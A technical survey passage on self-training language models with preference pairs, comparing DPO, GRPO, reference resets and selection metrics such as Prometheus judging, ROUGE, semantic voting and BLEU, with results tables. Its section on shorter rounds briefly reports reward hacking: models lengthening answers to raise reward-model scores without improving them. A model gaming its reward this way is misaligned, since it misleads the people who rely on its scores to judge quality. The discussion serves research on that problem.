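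Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, give a theoretical argument for repeatedly resetting the reference model. They construct a case in which the starting model gives an optimal answer at least one time in six, then train it with REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method. The average reward rises steadily, but the probability of the optimal answer falls to almost nothing as the model shifts towards answers that are good but not the best. Recovery can take exponentially many steps. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference does not prevent this collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow real improvement is too weak to keep the optimal answer likely. Repeatedly resetting the reference does prevent it, because a strong penalty can then keep each stage close to its starting point while still letting the model change a lot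 over many stages.

The proofs cover simplified versions of several reinforcement learning methods, but not DPO itself. They also take the reward as given. In self-training the reward is a proxy, and renewing the reference lets the model move just as far in a wrong direction. *TPMM-DPO* explains that if noisy preferences distort the model in one round, using that model as the next reference carries the distortion into the next round's objective, where it can grow. *ATLAS* (2026) compromises by replacing the reference only after checking how far the model has moved.

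Experiments do not give a single answer for all tasks on whether to update the reference model. Lanchantin and colleagues updated it in their maths runs because keeping it fixed raised the risk that answers would become very short and earn lower rewards. For general instructions, they kept the original reference throughout and still made large gains.

An alternative to step 5 of the loop is to restart from the original model each time and train only on the newly collected pairs. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) compares continuing with restarting in experiments on whether personality traits, such as misanthropy, grow stronger when a model trains on its own outputs. With restarts, the traits did not grow stronger from cycle to cycle in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. However, restarting also means the model has to relearn useful changes each time.

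### Three rounds with Prometheus as the judge

In their main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B versions of their fine-tuned Llama-2 for three rounds, with Prometheus as the judge. Each round used 3,000 new prompts, batches of eight pairs and five passes over the data, which makes 1,875 weight updates per round. Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models, so the changes between rows in the table below matter more than the scores themselves.

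The researchers also ran the same three rounds with best-of-N selection, again using Prometheus. As a further baseline, they fine-tuned Llama-2 on 12,000 UltraChat samples, matching the total number of prompts used to self-train a model. All scores in the table come from greedy decoding, except those in the second row, which use MBR with Prometheus to select each answer from 30 candidates. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates in per cent.

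| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| Starting model with MBR selection | 9.99 | 13.6 | 5.78 | 6.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 12,000 samples | 6.35 | 9.40 | 5.55 | 6.26 |
| Best-of-N, round 1 | 5.78 | 10.3 | 5.78 | 6.08 |
| Best-of-N, round 2 | 6.22 | 11.2 | 5.91 | 6.41 |
| Best-of-N, round 3 | 6.40 | 12.8 | 5.88 | 6.56 |
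| MBR, round 1 | 5.68 | 10.8 | 5.78 | 6.48 |
| MBR, round 2 | 7.22 | 13.9 | 6.11 | 6.73 |
| MBR, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After three rounds of MBR self-training, the 13B model had nearly doubled its win rate, and the 7B model had overtaken the untrained 13B model on both tests. In the third round, AlpacaEval scores still rose by 1.64 points for the 7B model and 1.4 for the 13B, while MT-Bench scores were nearly flat, rising by 0.03 and 0.02. The gains depended on the judge, because the same loop with ROUGE-1 as its metric produced almost no improvement.

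At 7B, MBR's advantage over best-of-N took more than one round to appear. After the first round, the two models were level on MT-Bench, and best-of-N was 0.1 points ahead on AlpacaEval, a difference well within the sampling error of 805 questions. By the third round, MBR led by about 2.5 points at both sizes. The gap may have grown because slightly better pairs produce a slightly better model, which then generates better candidates for the next round.

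The ordinary fine-tuning baseline was trained on GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to all 12,000 prompts. The self-trained models used those answers for only 3,000 prompts, and for the other 9,000 they used their own answers, graded by a 7-billion-parameter judge. Self-training with MBR beat the baseline on both tests and at both model sizes. With best-of-N, the 7B model effectively tied the baseline on AlpacaEval, finishing at 6.40 against 6.35.

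On AlpacaEval, the trained 13B model scored 15.3%, above the 13.6% its starting version reached with MBR selection. The trained 7B model scored 8.86%, below the 9.99% its starting version reached with selection. On MT-Bench, both trained models scored well above their starting versions with selection. Training can outperform selection because selection is limited to the starting model's answers, whereas in the second and third rounds of training the judge chooses among answers from a model that has already improved.

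Training also saves a lot of grading for any model in regular use. At 132 comparisons per prompt, the three rounds of training needed about 1.19 million grades. MBR selection among 30 candidates takes 870 grades per question, so it would reach the same total after about 1,370 questions.

### Fine-tuning on the best answer alone

A simpler method skips the pairs and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt, as Finkelstein and colleagues did in translation. Wu and colleagues tried this with the 7B model, using the same prompts. Its AlpacaEval scores over three rounds were 5.52, 6.75 and 6.48, compared with 5.68, 7.22 and 8.86 for DPO. Its MT-Bench scores were 5.48, 5.43 and 5.51, barely different from the starting score of 5.43.

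Wu and colleagues conclude that the model benefits most from contrasting its best and worst answers. The difference between the loss functions may explain this. Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the best answer, and many of those tokens also appear in the worst one. If all twelve answers to the limescale question begin by explaining what limescale is, fine-tuning reinforces that opening along with the advice. DPO raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst, so whatever they share largely cancels out and the training signal comes from where they differ.

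The two training methods also differed in ways unrelated to the rejected answer. Fine-tuning made three passes in batches of 32, or about 280 updates per round, compared with 1,875 for DPO. It also used a different optimiser and a learning rate ten times as high. These settings could explain some of the gap. Even so, fine-tuning did poorly, gaining 1.3 points on AlpacaEval compared with DPO's 3.7, and almost nothing on MT-Bench. The 7B model made similar gains from 12,000 of GPT-3.5's answers.

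### Which answers to pair

Pairing the best answer with the worst leaves the ten candidates in between unused. Following Yang and colleagues, Wu and colleagues tested making two pairs per prompt, best with median and median with worst. Over three rounds, the 7B model scored 4.95, 8.06 and 8.88 on AlpacaEval, ending with nearly the same score as with best–worst pairs (8.86). On MT-Bench it reached 5.97, slightly below the 6.14 from best–worst pairs. Doubling the number of pairs therefore brought no gain, and label errors may have cancelled the benefit of the extra data, since an unreliable judge is more likely to misorder two answers when their scores are close.

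Lanchantin and colleagues found a similar result on maths problems, where a program can check the final answer. Pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one worked about as well as using one random pair per problem.

The best–worst rule remained in use after Wu and colleagues' experiments. *BEACON* (2025) applies it to 16 candidates per prompt in each round of DPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and also tests a version that starts with three candidates and samples more only when that seems worthwhile. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested the rule on four Llama-3 and Mistral models, using a reward model as the scorer and raising the number of candidates from 5 to 200. Adding candidates did not consistently improve the models, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B became steadily worse.

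To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 answers per prompt and took the ones nearest to seven points in the distribution of scores: the lowest, the highest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. They trained each of four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings. Training worked best when the rejected answer lay about two standard deviations below the mean rather than at the very bottom. With that rejected answer and a chosen answer two standard deviations above the mean, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about three percentage points more than with highest–lowest pairs. Pairs whose scores were too close did far worse, with a win rate of 34.63% when the rejected answer lay only one standard deviation below the same chosen answer.

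The highest–lowest pairs also produced the lowest training loss but not the best model, which is another reason not to judge a run by its loss. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 random answers is probably broken in some obvious way, and a model can learn to avoid such answers without learning much about the difference between a decent answer and a good one.

Their practical rule is to pick the chosen answer from all the candidates and the rejected answer from a random five. With 400 candidates per prompt, this gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 49.1%, against 42.0% for highest–lowest pairs. But another team had already reported 48.2% with highest–lowest pairs from just five candidates. Sampling 80 times as many answers therefore added about one point, and the new rule mostly prevents the harm that extra candidates would otherwise do.

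Twelve candidates are probably few enough to be safe. If scores follow a bell curve, the lowest of twelve lies on average 1.6 standard deviations below the mean, between the lowest of five (1.2) and the position Xiao and colleagues found best (2). They trained for only one round, so their results do not show whether the best position shifts as the model improves and its candidates become more alike.

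Another approach is to label only the pairs the model should learn most from. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, first chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward. This did not consistently improve win rate over labelling random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did protect one fragile model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in ability. They did not test best–worst pairs, so their result is evidence against this kind of selection, but not against scoring all the candidates.

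### Which abilities changed

Self-training with Prometheus helped most with writing tasks and least with reasoning. After three rounds, mathematical reasoning was unchanged in the 7B model and worse in the 13B model. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the training prompts. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4o classified only 0.1% as mathematics and 0.1% as puzzles or logic, while creative writing made up 18.6% and business, technical and scientific writing another 19.0%. At that rate, a round of 3,000 prompts would contain about three maths problems. The measurement is also rough, because only 3.2% of AlpacaEval's instructions, or about 26, are mathematical.

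Lanchantin and colleagues saw a much clearer loss in a newer model. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct online on general user prompts with a reward model, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on a mixture of general prompts and maths problems, with a program checking the maths answers, raised accuracy to 57.3% and improved general instruction-following. A skill that the prompts leave out can therefore deteriorate, so choosing prompts deserves as much care as choosing pairs.

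Wu and colleagues checked for wider damage with four benchmarks: MMLU for academic knowledge, ARC Challenge for school science, HellaSwag for common sense and TruthfulQA for resistance to popular misconceptions. On the first three, no score changed by more than 0.3 points after MBR self-training. TruthfulQA rose by 1.0 point for the 7B model and fell by 1.0 for the 13B. None of the four benchmarks requires written-out mathematical solutions, so the stable scores don't rule out the loss of mathematical ability that the AlpacaEval results suggested.

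Benchmark scores do not always remain stable during training. Oh and colleagues trained small models for harmlessness with several judges, including DeBERTa, which they chose because it was weak. With DeBERTa as the judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting versions but lost more than ten points of average accuracy on standard benchmarks.

Answers grew steadily longer only under MBR self-training with DPO; best-of-N self-training and fine-tuning on the best answer lengthened them slightly. MT-Bench, unlike AlpacaEval, does not correct for length.

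### Shorter rounds and GRPO

Three rounds of 3,000 prompts is one of many options between offline DPO, which collects answers once and trains on them without sampling again, and online DPO, which samples new answers after every update. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that iterative DPO consistently beat offline DPO but required generating and annotating new answers each round.

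Lanchantin and colleagues, at Meta, varied how often the model that writes the answers receives the latest weights. They also tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method widely used to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to a prompt, without pairing them, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so rewards of 4, 3, 3 and 2 become +1, 0, 0 and −1. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. All the answers can contribute, but the current model has to generate them.

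The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model. They trained separate models for general instructions, where a reward model scored the outputs, and for mathematics, where a program checked the answers. The AlpacaEval column gives length-controlled win rates with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Updates between refreshes | AlpacaEval | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 32.0 | 47.4 |
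| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 39.4 | 53.7 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | – | 58.9 |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 61.1 | 57.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | 58.5 | – |
| Online DPO | 1 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 59.1 | 58.1 |

Refreshing the answers mattered far more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. On AlpacaEval, offline DPO gained 7.4 points, while every method that refreshed the answers gained at least 26 points. Refreshing after every update had little extra benefit. On maths, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well.

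Wu and colleagues refreshed the answers much less often, after 1,875 updates, or 15,000 pairs counting repeats over the five passes. The maths runs that refreshed every 100 updates used batches of 64, or 6,400 pairs between refreshes. For general instructions, a refresh every ten updates came after only 320 pairs, and Lanchantin and colleagues found an interval of 100 updates too unstable to use. More frequent rounds with fewer prompts might therefore have improved Wu and colleagues' results for the same number of judge calls. Nobody has tested this with MBR selection, and in the newer experiments neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues trained a model larger than 8 billion parameters.

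Frequent refreshing also gives the model more chances to exploit its scorer. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that fully online training is more vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers, and that a few offline rounds are a reasonable compromise. Lanchantin and colleagues saw a mild form of reward hacking: their reward model gave longer answers higher scores, and answers grew longer during training. They adjusted the reward for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

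## Word overlap and embedding similarity as the selection metric

Wu and colleagues also ran three rounds of self-training with ROUGE-1 as the selection metric instead of Prometheus. Without an outside judge, each candidate's score depended only on its word overlap with the model's other answers.

### Three rounds with ROUGE-1

The ROUGE rows in the published results appear to have their two middle columns swapped. As printed, the 7B model reaches 9.01 on MT-Bench, higher than any score for Llama-3-70B in the same paper, while the 13B model's AlpacaEval win rate drops from 8.24 to below 6. Neither fits the accompanying text, in which Wu and colleagues write that ROUGE brought no substantial gains and that performance declined in the third round. With the columns swapped back, the scores make sense:

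| Model | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 13B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.18 | 8.24 | 5.43 | 5.85 |
| ROUGE-1, round 1 | 4.66 | 7.65 | 5.61 | 5.98 |
| ROUGE-1, round 2 | 5.83 | 9.01 | 5.78 | 6.06 |
| ROUGE-1, round 3 | 5.42 | 8.31 | 5.67 | 5.91 |
| Prometheus, round 3 | 8.86 | 15.3 | 6.14 | 6.75 |

After one round, both models scored lower on AlpacaEval than before training. All four scores peaked in round 2 and fell in round 3, ending between 0.06 and 0.24 above their starting values. Even in round 2, the ROUGE-trained models scored lower than the models fine-tuned on 12,000 UltraChat samples on three of the four measures.

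The fall in round 3 is weak evidence of decline. Win rates on AlpacaEval fell by 0.41 and 0.70 points, but with 805 questions, the standard error is up to about 0.8 points for a win rate near 5% and up to about 1 point for one near 8%. The two tests also grade the same two models, so the four falls are not independent signs of decline. The evidence for a lack of progress is much stronger, because the same loop with Prometheus gained far more.

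### What overlap with the model's own answers measures

The most likely explanation is that overlap with a model's own samples measures how typical an answer is for that model, and typical answers are not always good. This is an inference from how the metric works, and no one has tested it directly. Wu and colleagues conclude only that the choice of metric matters, though one limitation they mention is that their method's consensus answer may not be the best.

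If two texts $a$ and $b$ have $|a|$ and $|b|$ words and share $m$ of them, their ROUGE-1 score is

$$\text{ROUGE-1}(a,b) = \frac{2m}{|a|+|b|}$$

Suppose eleven of the twelve answers to the limescale question are 200 words long, and any two of them share 120 words. Each of those pairs scores 240/400, or 0.60. The twelfth answer gives the same advice in 60 words, all of which appear in each of the other answers. It scores 120/260, or 0.46, against each of them, so it comes last and becomes the rejected answer, even though many people would prefer it. If the twelfth answer were instead an unusually thorough 500 words long and shared 140 words with each of the others, it would score only 0.40.

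Some answers that share few words with the other candidates deserve rejection, such as those that drift off the subject or repeat one sentence until they run out of space. A model fine-tuned on only 3,000 examples may produce enough of these for ROUGE pairs to be useful at first. Once the model mostly stops producing them, the lowest-scoring candidate is more often a sound answer that takes a different approach, and training against it doesn't help. The small rise by round 2 and the fall in round 3 fit this explanation, but changes of this size would fit several others too.

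Favouring typical answers can still improve a model. If the model reaches the right answer more often than any particular wrong one, agreement among its samples can identify good answers that a single attempt could miss. So although ROUGE failed on general instructions, agreement might still work on tasks where good answers resemble each other more.

### Why ROUGE helped without training

The typicality explanation does not easily account for one result from Wu and colleagues, who did slightly better than greedy decoding when they used ROUGE-1 only to pick among finished answers.

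Much of that gain probably came from random sampling, which beat greedy decoding even without selection. The self-trained models use greedy decoding, so they don't get this benefit. Only the part of the gain that comes from ranking could pass into the weights, and that part seems small.

Selection only requires a decent answer at the top of the ranking. If ROUGE puts a concise, correct answer last, the user gets another one, which may be nearly as good. In DPO, the rejected answer in every preference pair comes from the bottom of the ranking, so the same mistake trains the model to avoid the concise answer.

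The selection tests used the official chat models, but the training runs did not. Fine-tuning on the top-ranked answer alone would show how much harm the rejected answers do, but Wu and colleagues tried that only with Prometheus.

### Agreement among translations and summaries

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had more success with agreement in *Semantic Voting*. They replaced word overlap with embedding similarity and tested the method mainly on translation and summarisation, using six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

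For each prompt, the model writes 64 answers at a temperature of 0.7. A small embedding model called SimCSE measures how similar the answers are. A clustering algorithm then groups them, and the method discards everything outside the largest group. Within that group, the answer with the highest average similarity to the others is labeled chosen, and the answer with the lowest is labeled rejected. DPO trains the model on these pairs. Jiang and colleagues ran only one round, so their results cannot show whether the gains would have continued or reversed with more rounds.

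With clustering, the answer the model learns to avoid must come from the main group of candidates, whereas ROUGE self-training rejected the most unusual candidate of all. This fits Xiao and colleagues' finding that the very worst candidate makes a poor rejected answer. Llama-1B, which often went off topic, did consistently worse without clustering, but Qwen-1.5B did as well or slightly better without it.

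The table gives selected results as BLEU scores against human translations into English, except in the last two rows, which give ROUGE-L scores for summaries of news articles. The entropy column shows results for a rival method that ranks answers by the model's own confidence. It chooses the answer with the lowest entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was while writing, and rejects the one with the highest.

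| Model and task | Start | Semantic voting | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B, German | 16.12 | 18.04 | 18.21 |
| Qwen-1.5B, French | 13.63 | 20.34 | 19.77 |
| Llama-3B, German | 6.35 | 8.71 | 10.52 |
| Llama-3B, Russian | 3.63 | 5.42 | 11.34 |
| Qwen-7B, German | 16.42 | 20.19 | 7.32 |
| Llama-8B, German | 20.22 | 20.76 | 0 |
| Llama-8B, Spanish | 28.92 | 29.33 | 12.40 |
| Qwen-1.5B, news | 13.50 | 13.72 | 1.63 |
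| Llama-3B, news | 7.23 | 9.18 | 20.69 |

Semantic voting raised the word-overlap score in 32 of the 33 combinations of model and task, and lowered it by only 0.1 in the other. Entropy beat voting on this score in 14 of the 33, including all six tasks for Llama-3B, but in only seven on the neural metrics, which Jiang and colleagues used to check meaning as well as wording. Entropy also failed badly in some combinations, such as Llama-8B on German, whereas voting rarely did harm. Voting also needs very little computation, taking between 0.1% and 5% of the time that entropy and self-grading took to build the pairs.

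Some of the gains may reflect better formatting more than better writing. The models had to put their final answer in a marked box so a program could extract it. Llama-3B started at 7.23 on news summaries, less than half the 16.86 of the smaller Llama-1B, which suggests that many of its answers lacked the box or were cut off before reaching it. Voting leaves such answers out of the training pairs, but training on well-formed pairs could still make well-formed answers more common. Llama-8B, the strongest starting model, had less to gain in this way, and its BLEU scores rose by only 0.4 to 0.6 points.

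The models also trained on the texts that Jiang and colleagues later used for testing, although without seeing the reference answers. Most of the improvement carried over to new texts. On older translation tests not used in training, the average BLEU score rose from 18.60 to 20.91 for Qwen-1.5B and from 7.31 to 8.19 for Llama-1B, although Llama-1B's French score fell from 11.03 to 9.64.

### Reversing the preference pairs

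Training on almost any pairs might improve a model, for instance by reinforcing habits from its earlier training. To rule this out, Jiang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in every pair and trained again. If the voting scores carried no information about quality, the reversed pairs should work about as well as the originals.

Training on the reversed pairs always did worse than training on the originals, and it nearly always left the model worse than before training. Models that had gained more from the original pairs generally lost more from the reversed ones. Reversed training slightly improved the model in a few cases, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to the votes, but that improvement is too small to explain the main gains.

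Jiang and colleagues also checked the rankings directly, comparing the voting order of translations with the order given by MetricX, a neural metric that agrees well with human ratings. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.10 on Russian to 0.21 on French for Qwen-7B, and from 0.18 to 0.24 for Llama-8B. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.2 means that the two rankings agree on 60% of pairs of translations. The correlation is weak but positive, and the highest- and lowest-ranked translations in a large group should be easier to tell apart than two random ones.

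Wu and colleagues did not test training on reversed ROUGE pairs. If reversed pairs had produced models about as good as the original pairs did, overlap would carry almost no information about the quality of answers to general instructions. If they had produced much worse models, the metric would contain a useful signal that the original training did not use.

### Why the task matters

The source text determines most of what a correct translation contains. If a German sentence says that a ferry leaves at nine, good translations will all mention a ferry, a departure and nine o'clock. Mistakes tend to differ, so the correct versions are more alike than the faulty ones. One candidate might get the time wrong, while another turns the ferry into a train. Summaries can vary more, but they still have to draw on the same article.

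Good answers to a prompt such as "suggest a hobby for my retired father" might recommend birdwatching, woodturning or a choir, and they resemble each other no more than a good answer resembles a mediocre one. Choosing the answer most similar to the others therefore mostly favors the hobby the model mentions most often. Even in translation, where good answers are more alike, this method favors a mistake that most candidates share.

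Measurements by Jiang and colleagues support part of this account. Before training, the spread of Qwen-7B's answers in the embedding space was 22 to 24 for the four translation tasks and about 33 for the two summarisation tasks, so the translations resembled each other more than the summaries did. But the gains did not follow the same order. Qwen-7B improved by 4.25 points of ROUGE-L on news summaries, while its BLEU score for Russian rose by only 0.73. The two metrics are on different scales, and formatting may have inflated the summary scores, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

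Jiang and colleagues found evidence against this argument when they tried semantic voting on AlpacaEval, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, and saw general improvements there too. They reported win rates without mentioning a correction for length. Their models were newer than the Llama-2 models in the ROUGE experiment, and they used 64 candidates, while Wu and colleagues used 12. Agreement may therefore carry some information about quality even for open-ended prompts, at least over one round.

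The choice of embedding model can also matter. Jiang and colleagues tried four on translation. For Qwen-1.5B, all four raised the average BLEU score from 15.12 to between 17.80 and 18.50. For the weaker Llama-1B, which started at 3.60, the results ranged from 3.54 to 5.13, so one embedding model did not improve the score. The embedding models that Wu and colleagues tested for selection on AlpacaEval also ranged from harmful to mildly helpful.

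After the single round of voting, the spread among Qwen-7B's answers had fallen by 11% to 21%, depending on the task, while the variety of words within answers hardly changed. This fits the typicality argument that training on agreement makes a model's answers agree more. The next round would have less variety to choose from. Jiang and colleagues doubt that the narrowing matters in practice, because people rarely self-train a model over many rounds, and they suggest raising the sampling temperature where variety is important. The concern is harder to dismiss for a loop that is meant to repeat.

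### BLEU with references from elsewhere

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also scores candidates by word overlap, but uses BLEU to compare each one with an answer written by a person or by another model. The model in training still writes all the candidates.

In full, the BLEU score is

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right), \qquad \text{BP} = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-r/c}\right)$$

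Here $p_n$ is the fraction of the candidate's $n$-word sequences that also appear in the reference, and $w_n$ is a weight, usually a quarter. The candidate's length is $c$, and the reference's length is $r$. If the candidate repeats a sequence, it counts as a match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. With several references, a sequence can match any of them, and the length penalty uses the reference closest in length to the candidate.

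Machine translation researchers tried word-overlap rewards long before Chang and colleagues did. Chang and colleagues report that those attempts had unstable training and output that got worse. They add that BLEU has since gained a reputation for agreeing poorly with human judgement, including in translation. They credit their own better results to stronger starting models, better references and newer training algorithms.

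They first checked how well BLEU predicts people's preferences. They took 889 user comparisons from Chatbot Arena, leaving out ties, and predicted that the answer with the higher BLEU score would win. The references came from other language models. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Method of predicting the winner | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
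| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

Chang and colleagues give two figures for a larger 27-billion-parameter reward model, 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the main analysis. With 889 comparisons, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so BLEU is not far behind either figure.

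All four BLEU rows use the same formula, but agreement varies by 13 points depending on who wrote the references. With references from a half-billion-parameter model, BLEU did worse than a rule that uses only length. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much stronger model, but its references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. A long reference contains many word sequences that neither answer could match, and Chang and colleagues think these obscure the difference between the two answers.

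One of their examples shows how counting words can reward correct facts. A user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. Claude's reference had a heading for each language and gave the figure as 6.1 billion. An answer that matched the headings and the figure got a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other answer got 0.10. BLEU rewarded the right figure only because the reference contained it. If the references were the model's other candidates, the same formula would reward whichever figure most of them gave.

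Across 18,219 Arena comparisons, BLEU, which scores word overlap, came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same formula or argument can be written in many ways.

### Training on the BLEU score

Chang and colleagues drew on a pool of 50,000 prompts with reference answers from Tulu 3, a public collection of training data. People had written 45% of the answers and language models the rest. For each starting model, they selected the 5,000 prompts on which its own answers overlapped least with the references. They then trained the model on those prompts with GRPO for one pass, sampling eight answers per prompt. The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 100, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

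| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many updates as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

The random reward assigns each answer a number between 0 and 1 regardless of its content. It serves as a control because earlier work had found that random rewards could improve some Qwen models at mathematics, apparently by bringing out abilities they already had. For general instructions, random rewards raised the 7B model's score by one point and lowered the 3B model's by more than four. BLEU raised them by 10.3 and 3.7 points respectively, so the gains depend on what the reward measures.

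BLEU nearly matched the reward model on the larger Qwen model and slightly outperformed it on Llama. Two of the researchers, who had not set up the comparison, also judged 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models blind. They rated the BLEU-trained model's answer as at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases. Because ties counted in BLEU's favour, these figures show rough equality at best.

One pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the same references scores much lower than GRPO with a BLEU reward on the Qwen models, but it involves far fewer updates. With equal numbers of updates, fine-tuning beat BLEU by 1.2 points on the 7B model and 3.9 on the 3B, and practically tied with it on Llama. Chang and colleagues rightly say that no comparison between the two methods is completely fair. But if fine-tuning on the references works as well as rewarding overlap with them, most of the improvement probably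 comes from the references.

Training with BLEU may still produce more accurate answers. On LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers, the BLEU-trained 7B model scored 89.0 for factual support, compared with 87.0 for the model trained with the reward model and 81.6 for the model fine-tuned for a single pass. Chang and colleagues did not report this score for the model fine-tuned for longer.

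Even with good references, the models' stock phrases became more common. After BLEU training, the 3B Qwen model opened 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!" and the 7B model 27.1%, although the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the references. Models trained with the reward model similarly tended to open with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplifies slight tendencies left over from Qwen's earlier training. BLEU uses the references only to rank what the model writes, so a phrase that appears in most of the candidates can spread without earning any reward.

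### Changing the references, the formula or the prompts

In a further set of runs, Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts and changed only the source of the references.

| Source of the references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 45.3 |
| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
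| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

With Gemini's references, the model performed almost exactly as it had before training, probably because the references were too long for it to match. They averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training. Against a reference of average length, the brevity penalty would cut the score of even the longest possible answer by 27%.

Apart from Gemini, the results span only about four points, and they do not simply follow the strength of the model that wrote the references. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is about the same size as the model in training, yet its references worked nearly as well as Claude's, so references probably don't have to come from a much stronger model. But Meta had already given Llama extensive instruction training, which the Qwen base model lacked. Qwen could therefore learn something from Llama's answers that it could not learn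 from its own.

Changing the formula had a smaller effect than changing the references. With the same five sources of references, selecting with either BLEU or BERTScore gave 44.2, and selecting with a combination of BLEU and ROUGE-L gave 41.6. Scores varied by 2.6 points across formulas, compared with 10.7 across references, or 4.1 without Gemini. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little.

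The choice of prompts mattered as much as the choice of references. With Tulu 3 references throughout, the model scored 45.3 after training on the 1,000 hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random prompts and 38.8 after training on prompts of medium difficulty. Training on the easiest prompts lowered the score slightly, from the starting model's 34.3 to 33.4. The model's answers to these prompts already overlapped heavily with the references, so it had little left to learn from the reward.

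This last result is directly relevant to the ROUGE experiment. When the references are the model's own candidates, they necessarily resemble its answers, so every prompt is easy in this sense. The parallel is not exact, because an easy prompt in Tulu 3 may also be a simple one with a short, predictable answer. But the result is a second reason to expect that overlap improves a model only to the extent that the references differ from what the model would write anyway.

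### The missing comparison

These experiments suggest that an overlap metric's formula matters less than where its references come from and whether good answers to the task look alike. Controlled comparisons support only part of this conclusion. Chang and colleagues varied the references while holding the model and the formula fixed, but never used the model's own candidates as references. Jiang and colleagues used only the model's own candidates as references, and Wu and colleagues did the same with ROUGE.

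The three studies differ in almost every part of their setup. The ROUGE experiment used Llama-2, DPO, twelve candidates and three rounds on ordinary chat prompts. The BLEU experiments used newer models, GRPO and prompts chosen for their difficulty, and had no separate rounds. Any of these differences could explain some of the gap between almost no gain and a gain of ten points.

No study has yet compared a model's own answers with outside answers as references, using the same model and overlap metric over several rounds. The setup of Wu and colleagues would suit this test well because their UltraChat prompts already come with answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Scoring twelve candidates against the GPT-3.5-Turbo answer would take 12 ROUGE comparisons per prompt, fewer than the 66 needed to compare the candidates with each other.

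If the source of the references is what matters, the arm with outside references should keep improving after the other has stalled. The experiment would also need a control fine-tuned directly on the GPT-3.5 answers for the same number of updates, since the BLEU experiments suggest that copying the references may work just as well. The simplest separate test of the claim about tasks would be to run semantic voting on translation for a second and third round. If BLEU scores kept rising, agreement would be a usable metric for tasks with very similar answers. If they fell back as the ROUGE scores did, the single-round gains would seem to come from removing a weak model's worst outputs, which can only happen once.

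## The model's own judgement as the selection metric

A model can grade its own answers, which removes the need for a separate judge or for answers from other sources. Wu and colleagues used a separate model, Prometheus, as the judge in their main experiments, and the BLEU rewards of Chang and colleagues relied on answers from people or other models. The obvious risk of self-grading is that a model with a mistaken belief will write it into its answers and then approve of it as a judge.

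### How a model can score its own answers

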